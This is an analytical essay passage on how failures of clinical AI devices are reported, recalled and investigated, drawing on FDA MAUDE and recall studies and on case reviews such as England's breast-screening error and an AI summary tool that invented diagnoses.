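Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain incidents to the FDA, and anyone else may. The agency publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* describes a typical entry as listing the device and its maker, the type of event, some dates, and a short account of what happened. Makers of some products can send grouped summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls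 of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for summary reporting.

The FDA also keeps records of recalls. The manufacturer usually starts a recall, and the FDA then classifies how serious it is. Hospitals do not always have to stop using the product, because the company may be able to fix it with a software update or new instructions.

Follow-up studies are a third source, but a small one for AI. The FDA can require a study as a condition of premarket approval and can order one for certain other devices. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which normally carries no such condition.

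### From the bedside to the database

Suppose the image reader leaves a small bleed unmarked, the radiologist also misses it, and the patient goes home and returns unconscious the next day. The FDA may never hear about the software's part in this, because the report can be lost at any of these points:

1. **Recognition.** The doctors find the bleed on the first scan and record it as the radiologist's miss. Nobody checks what the software showed.
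2. **Telling someone.** The radiologist knows that the software missed it too, but does not tell the staff who file device reports.
3. **Deciding to file.** The hospital decides that the device did not contribute, since its maker never claimed that it would catch every bleed.
4. **Filling in the form.** The report has to go under malfunction, injury or death. None of these describes a tool that has drifted, or one that works badly for a particular group of patients.
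5. **Jurisdiction.** If the tool is an AI scribe that no device regulator covers, even a diligent hospital may have nowhere obvious to send the report.

If half of such events passed each of the first four steps, one in 16 would arrive in a usable form. The one-half figure is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real share.

Some problems are never reported. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a triage tool that emergency doctors find useless and ignore. Because nobody has been hurt and nothing has broken, nobody files a report, and other hospitals go on buying the tool.

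The reports that regulators do receive can be misleading. In January 2019 a patient got a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result had been wrong. The database lists this as an injury, although the company investigated and blamed a human analyst rather than the software. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' sample involved users of a home glucose meter, and the relatives who called the company did not blame the device in either case.

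### 943 reports in 14 years

Babic and colleagues searched for reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices cleared through 510(k) and found 943. About 91% of these reports were of malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI.

| Product category | Reports |
|---|---|
| bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples | 319 |
| Dario home glucose monitor | 275 |
| HeartFlow analysis | 101 |
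| Software that triages scans, such as head CTs with suspected bleeding | 2 |
| Sixteen other categories | 246 |

The first two products account for 63% of the reports. The article's claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% can't be right, because the four largest categories in its own breakdown account for only 82%. Either way, the reports are heavily concentrated, mostly in products that work nothing like an image reader or a sepsis score. When a microbe identification system names the wrong bacterium, a laboratory can confirm the error with another test, which may be one reason people report it.

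The date is missing from 32% of the 943 entries, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. All 943 lack the place where the event happened, which matters especially for AI because its performance varies by site. An analyst could not tell from these fields whether complaints about a product came from one site or fifty.

In Ren and colleagues' sample, which runs to August 2024, only 52 of the 903 AI devices had an entry in MAUDE. Some of the other 94% must have made errors, but the reporting rules were not written to collect the misses that any classifier is expected to make.

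### How many devices companies have recalled

Three studies give broadly similar recall rates for AI-enabled devices. Ren and colleagues found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Their device and recall data came from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so that earlier article does not independently confirm their rate. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a rate of 5.8% for devices cleared by July 2023 and describes this as lower than the rate for 510(k) devices without AI.

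Lee and colleagues also report that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices were new when the study ended, which skews the observed recalls towards early ones. A device that has been on sale for 18 months, for example, cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year. For the same reason, a low overall recall rate is not very reassuring. Their survival estimates are a better guide, with about 3.4% of devices having a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five.

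Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 were for delays or problems with how the product functioned. Ren and colleagues examined the problems reported for each of the 43 recalled devices. The most common was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, reported for 12 devices, followed by software faults, reported for 11. A company can correct a software fault with an update, but a problem of use may also need retraining or a different workflow, which only the hospital can provide.

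### Do untested devices fail more often?

In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. If testing explained this threefold gap, regulators would have a strong reason to require more testing before sale.

Much of the gap disappears after adjustment for other device features. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, the model's estimated risk of recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The article's headline finding concerns a different group, devices with missing information about a study. Their hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high, but the 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no difference.

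Hardware probably explains part of the crude gap. Products that combine software with a machine had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for standalone software, and a company may recall a scanner for reasons unrelated to its AI. But the adjustment may also have gone too far, because it included safety problems reported after sale. If poor testing causes those problems and they lead to recalls, adjusting for them hides some of the effect of poor testing.

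According to *PROACTIVE-AI*, Lee and colleagues found that the two strongest independent predictors of recall were a lack of clinical validation and being made by a publicly traded company. Such companies tend to be large and may sell more units, which gives more users a chance to find each fault. It seems likely that poorly tested devices fail more often, but recall records are a weak way to measure how much more often.

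The records also show that incident reports contribute little to finding faults. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in Europe. The researchers matched records by name, so they may have missed some matches. If they didn't, the faults in those 22 devices were found another way, perhaps through the companies' own testing or complaints that never became formal reports.

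### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

The number of reports about a tool depends on three things:

reports = uses × harmful errors per use × share of errors reported.

A regulator that knows only the number of reports cannot work out the error rate. Here are two invented tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful errors per 10,000 uses | 1 | 10 |
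| Harmful errors | 100 | 100 |
| Share reported | 20% | 2% |
| Reports | 20 | 2 |

Tool B is ten times as dangerous per use but has a tenth as many reports, perhaps because its users are less able to recognise its errors or its maker is less careful about filing reports. Babic and colleagues similarly note that the manufacturers of the two products with the most reports may just be unusually diligent about filing them.

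A few reports can also describe a serious problem. The same sample has only two reports about a platform that lets staff monitor patients' heart rhythms remotely, and according to both, it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Knowing the number of uses would fix part of the problem. Hospitals and manufacturers usually have this figure, since software can count how often it runs, but the incident reports don't include it. The share of errors that people report is much harder to measure, because someone would have to audit a sample of cases, count the harmful errors and check how many had led to a report.

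### What carries over from drug safety

Drug regulators also rely on incomplete reports, yet they have used them to find rare harms. RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of babies with intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Most had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one in 10,000 infants, which is too rare for a single hospital to notice.

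Fifteen reports were enough because the illness was distinctive, it followed soon after the dose, and officials knew roughly how common it was in unvaccinated babies and how many doses doctors had given. When an AI image reader contributes to a missed bleed, the error is much less conspicuous, because radiologists also miss bleeds without AI and few hospitals know how often.

When regulators do not know how many people took a drug, they can compare reports with one another. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

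PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention a particular harm, and *b* is the number that mention other harms. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. If 20 of 200 reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 for other drugs, the ratio is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. A high ratio doesn't prove that the drug damages the liver, but it helps the regulator decide what to investigate.

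The same calculation would work for AI if reports described errors consistently and specifically, for example as "missed bleed, older patient, scan with motion artefact". A ratio based on "malfunction" would provide almost no information when nine in ten reports have that label.

Software also varies in ways that a medicine does not. An image reader can change with each update, and the same version can behave differently with another hospital's scanners. Pooling reports under the product's name could therefore hide a fault that affects one version or site. Each report would need to include the software version, the site's equipment and the output the clinician saw.

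The use of software should be easier to track than the use of drugs. The FDA has to search insurance and medical records through its Sentinel system to find out who took a drug and what happened to them. An AI tool can automatically record each use and the software version, and the manufacturer could send the regulator monthly totals. Hospitals would still have to link those uses to patients' outcomes.

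Babic and colleagues propose something similar but less demanding. Manufacturers would tell the FDA every three months about substantial changes in a product's training data or in the conditions in which hospitals use it, and would check whether similar patients get similar results. They also suggest labels that state which patients a company tested its product on, and cite as a precedent ONC's model cards, which ONC has since dropped.

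### What regulators are doing about the gap

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency was mainly interested in methods already working at scale in clinical settings. It asked what data people use, what result triggers a closer look, how they respond when performance falls, and how users' behaviour changes performance over time. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

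The FDA described that request as a basis for discussion only, and no rule or guidance appears to have come directly from it. In its agenda for future guidance, the FDA lists the final version of its advice on managing AI devices through their life cycle on the "B-list", which is for lower priorities.

In August 2026 the FDA published another discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not set policy either. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the paper's options for monitoring after sale: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes in a language model that another company supplies. It has not settled which layer should do the monitoring,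 since it asks how to divide the work between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies.

The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Its most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for better monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says that the agency has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it, and that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The exchange makes sense only if the monitoring can find faults quickly. If it consisted of reports like those in MAUDE, patients would take on more risk at the start and get little protection in return.

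In Britain, one of the first products in the MHRA's AI Airlock was a monitoring service from the company Newton's Tree, designed to help hospitals notice when an AI tool's performance changes. Clinicians and patients can also report problems with AI devices through the Yellow Card scheme, originally created for drugs. Like MAUDE, the scheme relies on someone first suspecting the software.

European device law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, and also any statistically significant increase in less serious ones if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. This "trend reporting" suits AI better than reports of single cases because it deals with rates, so in principle it could pick up a rise in missed bleeds. It still depends on hospitals telling the manufacturer about the misses.

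European records are hard to pool. The incident module of EUDAMED, the EU's central device database, was not among the parts that became compulsory in May 2026. Ren and colleagues had to gather safety notices from the websites of regulators in 18 countries. After they removed irrelevant and duplicate notices, 179 remained, concerning 39 of the 903 devices.

Professional bodies can collect the routine results that regulators lack. The American College of Radiology launched the Assess-AI registry in 2024. Participating sites send the AI's results along with information from the radiologists' reports, and can compare their figures with other sites'. The registry counts uses, but like other comparisons with radiologists' reports, it misses the AI's mistakes that radiologists accept. Participation is also voluntary, so the hospitals with the least oversight may be the least likely to join.

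### Have regulators caught anything that hospitals missed?

None of the report and recall studies described here documents a case in which a regulator found a fault in a clinical AI tool before the manufacturer or the hospitals using it did. Such cases may still exist, because the studies classify recalls by cause and do not record who first noticed the problem.

In April 2022, the FDA warned health care providers about software that looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain. The software is meant only to move urgent scans up the radiologist's list, but evidence from real-world use suggested that some providers did not understand this limit. A doctor who treated an unflagged scan as clear could miss a stroke. The FDA could warn every hospital about misuse that staff at any one of them might have considered normal practice. Some of the evidence presumably came from hospitals,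 though, so the FDA probably did not discover the problem alone.

In the case of the first Epic sepsis model, it was hospital researchers, not a regulator, who exposed the problem.

Regulators have a clearer advantage once somebody has found a fault, because a recall can reach every customer. In Lee and colleagues' study, the 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors covered about 935,000 units. But correction can be slow. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

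## Investigations of failures that passed through several layers

Recall records seldom show who first noticed a fault or who could have noticed it sooner. An investigation of a single failure sometimes shows this, and it can also test whether the cause was diffusion of responsibility, as when a hospital committee skips a check because it believes the IT department is doing it. Naming an owner for the check would help in that case, but it would mostly determine who gets blamed if the committee lacks the data, time or power to act.

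The four cases below run from the best documented to the least. The last consists largely of allegations.

### Breast-screening invitations in England

In May 2018 England's health secretary told Parliament that, because of a computer error, up to 450,000 women might not have been invited to their final breast screening. The software followed fixed rules, so it was not clinical AI, but the subsequent inquiry examined divided responsibility in unusual detail. The problem came from one sentence in a document, and the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that the software had largely worked as its designers intended.

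Since the late 1980s, screening units had selected women by year of birth and invited them every three years, with the last invitation in the year they turned 68, 69 or 70. In November 2013, a new service specification, which sets out what units must deliver, said that invitations should continue every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71".

For example, a woman born in December 1946 might have received an invitation from her unit in early 2014, when she was 67. Three years later she would have been 70 and entitled to another under the specification, but the software would have left her out because she would turn 71 later that year. About one woman in six received her last routine invitation at 67.

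No organisation could explain how the specification had been approved. Several of them had a chance to notice the mismatch:

| Body | What it could see | Why it did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Screening units | Their own invitation lists, and the specification | Nobody told them that the policy had changed, and their standard letters still described the old practice |
| Software supplier | The code | It compared the code with the original design, and the two matched |
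| Public Health England (PHE), which advised on screening and inspected units | Units' work, about every three years; national data from 2016 | Its inspectors had no clear instruction on which ages to check |
| NHS England, which held the contracts | Performance figures | The figures did not define "70", and the missing women were too few to stand out |
| Department of Health | 32 indicators, one of them on breast screening | Its review meetings covered too much to examine one programme closely |

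In March 2017 staff at one unit in the West Midlands noticed that the software ignored the month of birth, and asked the supplier to change it. The supplier replied that the program was working as designed. That October Public Health England (PHE) told units to use backup reports to find women who were due another invitation before they turned 71. According to PHE's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018), this workaround failed because code for a research trial, running in 67 of the 80 screening services, blocked the extra invitations.

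PHE identified the problem in January 2018, about four years after the specification appeared, using a national database it had introduced in 2016, but it misunderstood what it had found. The trial's researchers explained that their code matched how the programme had always run, and PHE's own quality assurance lead pointed out that nobody had ever defined the upper age in years and months. PHE still treated the 2013 sentence as policy, relying on legal advice based on incomplete facts.

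The figure of 450,000 was the highest possible estimate and included women who had moved or died. The estimate fell to 195,565 in June and later to about 122,000. The Review found that, over nine years, only around 5,000 women had not received an invitation they should have had under the established practice. Staff errors in using complicated software probably caused many of these cases.

This case provides direct evidence of diffusion of responsibility, at least between organisations. PHE reports that some people thought it managed the units' performance, when its job was to advise them and help them improve. NHS England was responsible for enforcing the contracts. The confusion was understandable, because the same inspection teams had to intervene over major concerns before a reorganisation in 2013. PHE had an interest in this version of events, and apart from the trial's leaders it interviewed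 only its own staff. But its account is compatible with that of the independent Review, which found that no senior person was responsible for the programme as a whole and that NHS England had not held units to their contracts.

A named owner would probably have helped, if only because the West Midlands unit could have taken its question to someone other than the supplier. But the owner might still have approved the same document, because nobody had connected the new sentence with the software, and before 2016 nobody had national data that could reveal the gap.

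A later review by Sir Mike Richards proposed making NHS England alone responsible for screening, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Review of England screening programs seeks broad change*. His report, NHS England's *Independent Review of Adult Screening Programmes in England* (2019), also recommended sending inspectors' findings to the care regulator, which has the power to act on them. In the meantime the government chose to keep the upper age limit of 70 years and 364 days (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2019), although the limit had originated in an accidental sentence.

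### Chat tools in American veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its health staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff were using them for clinical work without the safeguards that VA applied to similar software. It identified no patients who had been harmed.

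In an application where staff shared their prompts, 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes. VA was also piloting an AI scribe that does much the same job. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", which meant testing it before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, but not the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text that can go into a patient's record, rather than finding existing pages.

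The two offices in charge of health AI knew about the clinical use because they hosted the forums where staff discussed it. They had no formal relationship with each other and had not worked with VA's National Center for Patient Safety on introducing the tools. The center's AI lead had managed to get one meeting with the digital health office. In 2025 the center asked to have AI added to the list of causes in the incident reporting system, but the military health agency that shares the system had not made a formal decision.

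The inspectors searched that system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI at all. This is poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong. The inspectors cite Asgari and colleagues' figures for invented content in AI-written notes. At those rates (1.5% of sentences invented, 44% of those serious), 1,000 notes of 30 sentences each would contain

30,000 × 0.015 × 0.44 ≈ 200

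serious inventions before anyone reviewed them. VA's tools may do better or worse than the one Asgari's team tested. But staff had no category for such an error, and VA had no means of finding out afterwards which notes AI had written.

Diffusion of responsibility does not explain the leaders' behaviour well, because they had not assumed that another office was checking the tools. One of them told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice meant the individual user. This was consistent with a White House memorandum against needless bureaucracy, which also calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk.

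Clinicians may have assumed that VA had vetted any tool it supplied, which would be diffusion of responsibility. The inspectors interviewed leaders rather than clinicians, so the review does not show whether this happened. The patient safety staff wanted to be involved but lacked the authority to insist.

Giving the two AI offices a single owner might have made it easier to involve the safety staff. Adding an AI category to incident reports and labeling notes drafted by AI are more direct remedies. After the inspector general's early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), VA gave the patient safety center a place on its AI assessment subcommittee. VA expects to complete its response to the recommendations in April 2027, 15 months after the warning.

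### A reviewer who caught the error and saved it anyway

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening in London, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the mistake to a summary in his medical record written by Annie, a tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for general practices.

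The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time of the entry. The summary instead described chest pain and probable angina, type 2 diabetes, and a list of medicines with doses. It listed the hospital as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City". Those details look like placeholder text, so the tool may have used a sample document or filled in a blank one, but the cause is unknown. Anima Health did not answer the reporter's questions.

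According to an NHS representative, the staff member who reviewed the summary noticed that it was wrong and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The eye-screening service apparently relied on the saved record and would have had no reason to doubt a diagnosis of diabetes. The mistake was discovered the day after the man opened the letter, when a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and went through his medical history with him. Nolan does not say how long the false entry had been in the record.

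This account does not support diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. The reviewer knew that checking was their job, did it, and found the error, but did not correct the record despite having the information and authority to do so. Naming an owner for the check would have made no difference, because it already had a named owner.

The NHS representative called the mistake a one-off human error, but the software's design also matters. If the software had required someone to confirm each new diagnosis against the hospital letter before a draft could enter the record, a distracted reviewer would have left the draft unfinished instead of letting the error through. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are fairly inevitable when the AI's summaries are completely inaccurate.

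Regulation offered little protection. Annie was a self-certified Class I device, and the arrangement relied on human review to catch errors, but that review failed. The company was seeking registration in a higher class when the article appeared.

The patient, who does not belong to any of the four layers, provided the decisive information. Patients have caught errors in other cases too. A news report quoted in a forum thread on *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) says that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found cases where patients spotted mistakes in AI-written notes that doctors had missed. In one, the notes said that a woman's scan showed serious nerve damage when it had shown none. The woman, who worked in the health service, questioned the notes. A patient with less medical knowledge, or one for whom the false diagnosis was plausible, might not have questioned them.

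### Allegations about a surgical navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, compared the reports the FDA received about the device before and after the change. The FDA received eight reports in about three years without AI, including one of an injury. It received at least 100 in about four years with AI, and these described injuries to at least ten people.

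Reuters established that these reports exist, but the reports do not show that AI caused any injury. Without the number of operations, nobody can tell whether the system became more dangerous or just more widely used. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that there is no credible evidence of a causal connection and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

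Two patients who had strokes after operations in June 2022 and May 2023 have sued, alleging that the system's AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. One patient alleges that the system misled the surgeon about where his instruments were. The other alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims, partly because a court order keeps the supporting documents confidential. Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it distributed the system but did not design or make it.

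The same surgeon performed both operations. He had also been a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024. The payments do not show that he did anything wrong, but they complicate his position as an independent check on the product.

The cause is in dispute, so we cannot say which layer failed. The reporting includes little about what the hospitals knew. FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency had lost about 15 of the 40 people in its main unit for assessing AI devices, but those losses came in 2025 and cannot explain a failure to act in 2022 or 2023. There is also no evidence that one party held back because it thought another was checking. If the allegations are true, the surgeon lacked accurate information, and the company went ahead despite being warned.

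### How liability is shared afterwards

In a malpractice claim, the patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* describes the standard as the care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would give in similar circumstances. The surgeon is currently responsible for the decision, so following a faulty recommendation does not automatically excuse them. But the surgeons' white paper raises the question of whether a surgeon might also be negligent for ignoring a recommendation that turns out to have been better than their own judgement.

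A developer can also be liable for designing the product badly or failing to warn about its risks, and a hospital for introducing or supervising it negligently. In most American states, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. Instructions to check every output may therefore help the manufacturer in court, even if the clinician had no time to follow them.

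The European Union has made it easier to bring claims against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the company was careless.

Liability also depends on injury. The London patient had a worrying evening and an unnecessary letter, so he would have little to claim for, although review failed as completely as if he had received the wrong drug. Courts therefore put little pressure on a practice to fix an error that happens to be harmless the first time.

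### What mock jurors make of a missed finding

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects jurors' views in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers varied what the AI had done with the same scan. Approximate shares siding with the patient were:

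| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It also missed the finding | 50% | 64% |
| It flagged the finding | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had been right, the share of participants who sided with the patient rose by about 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI had also been wrong, the radiologist got no statistically clear benefit. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

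In an earlier experiment about treatment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. Doctors were safer from blame if they accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care, but they did not get the same protection by rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving standard care.

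These results give radiologists a reason to follow flags they do not believe. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool raised 135 alarms, of which 95 were false. Acting on all of them means ordering tests for 95 people who do not need them, but patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan. A doctor who tries to dismiss only the false alarms will eventually dismiss a true one, and the patient's lawyer can then show the jury the AI's mark. Following every flag is therefore safer for the doctor, but it removes the judgement that human review was supposed to add.

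A hospital that fears such evidence could also delete the AI's output once the radiologist has reported the scan. It would then lose the records it needs to monitor both the software and its radiologists.

The experiments have limits. Participants read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Most American malpractice claims never reach a jury, though lawyers consider likely verdicts when they negotiate. In England a judge decides such cases. The experiments also measured jurors' opinions rather than doctors' behaviour, so the push towards following AI is plausible but has not been tested directly.

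### What case investigations cannot show

Only failures that somebody discovers can lead to an investigation. PHE found the screening mismatch because a new database happened to reveal it. The London error was discovered because diabetes was implausible in a fit man of his age and a nurse saw him the next day. The same false entry in the record of an overweight 60-year-old might have stayed there for years. Published cases therefore over-represent errors that were absurd or were noticed by someone willing to complain.

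Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) showed a related effect in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient was injured, varying only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was described as permanent. The West Midlands unit's query in March 2017 now looks like an obvious missed warning, but the supplier saw it as a request to change a program that was working as specified.

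Investigators can also disagree about what the failure was. PHE's report describes a system failure that left more than 120,000 women without a screening offer. The independent Review says that if the 2013 sentence did not change the policy, "there was no incident". Manufacturers often investigate their own products. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed an event in one case. The company may be right, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

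Errors that reviewers catch leave few records. If the London reviewer had saved the corrected version, the patient would have noticed nothing, and no reporter would have written about a summary that invented a heart condition. Published cases show when review failed but not when it worked, so readers cannot use them to calculate how often reviewers catch errors. The study of Penda Health's records could estimate that rate only because the software had kept both the AI's advice and the clinician's final note. Hospitals that keep both could do the same.
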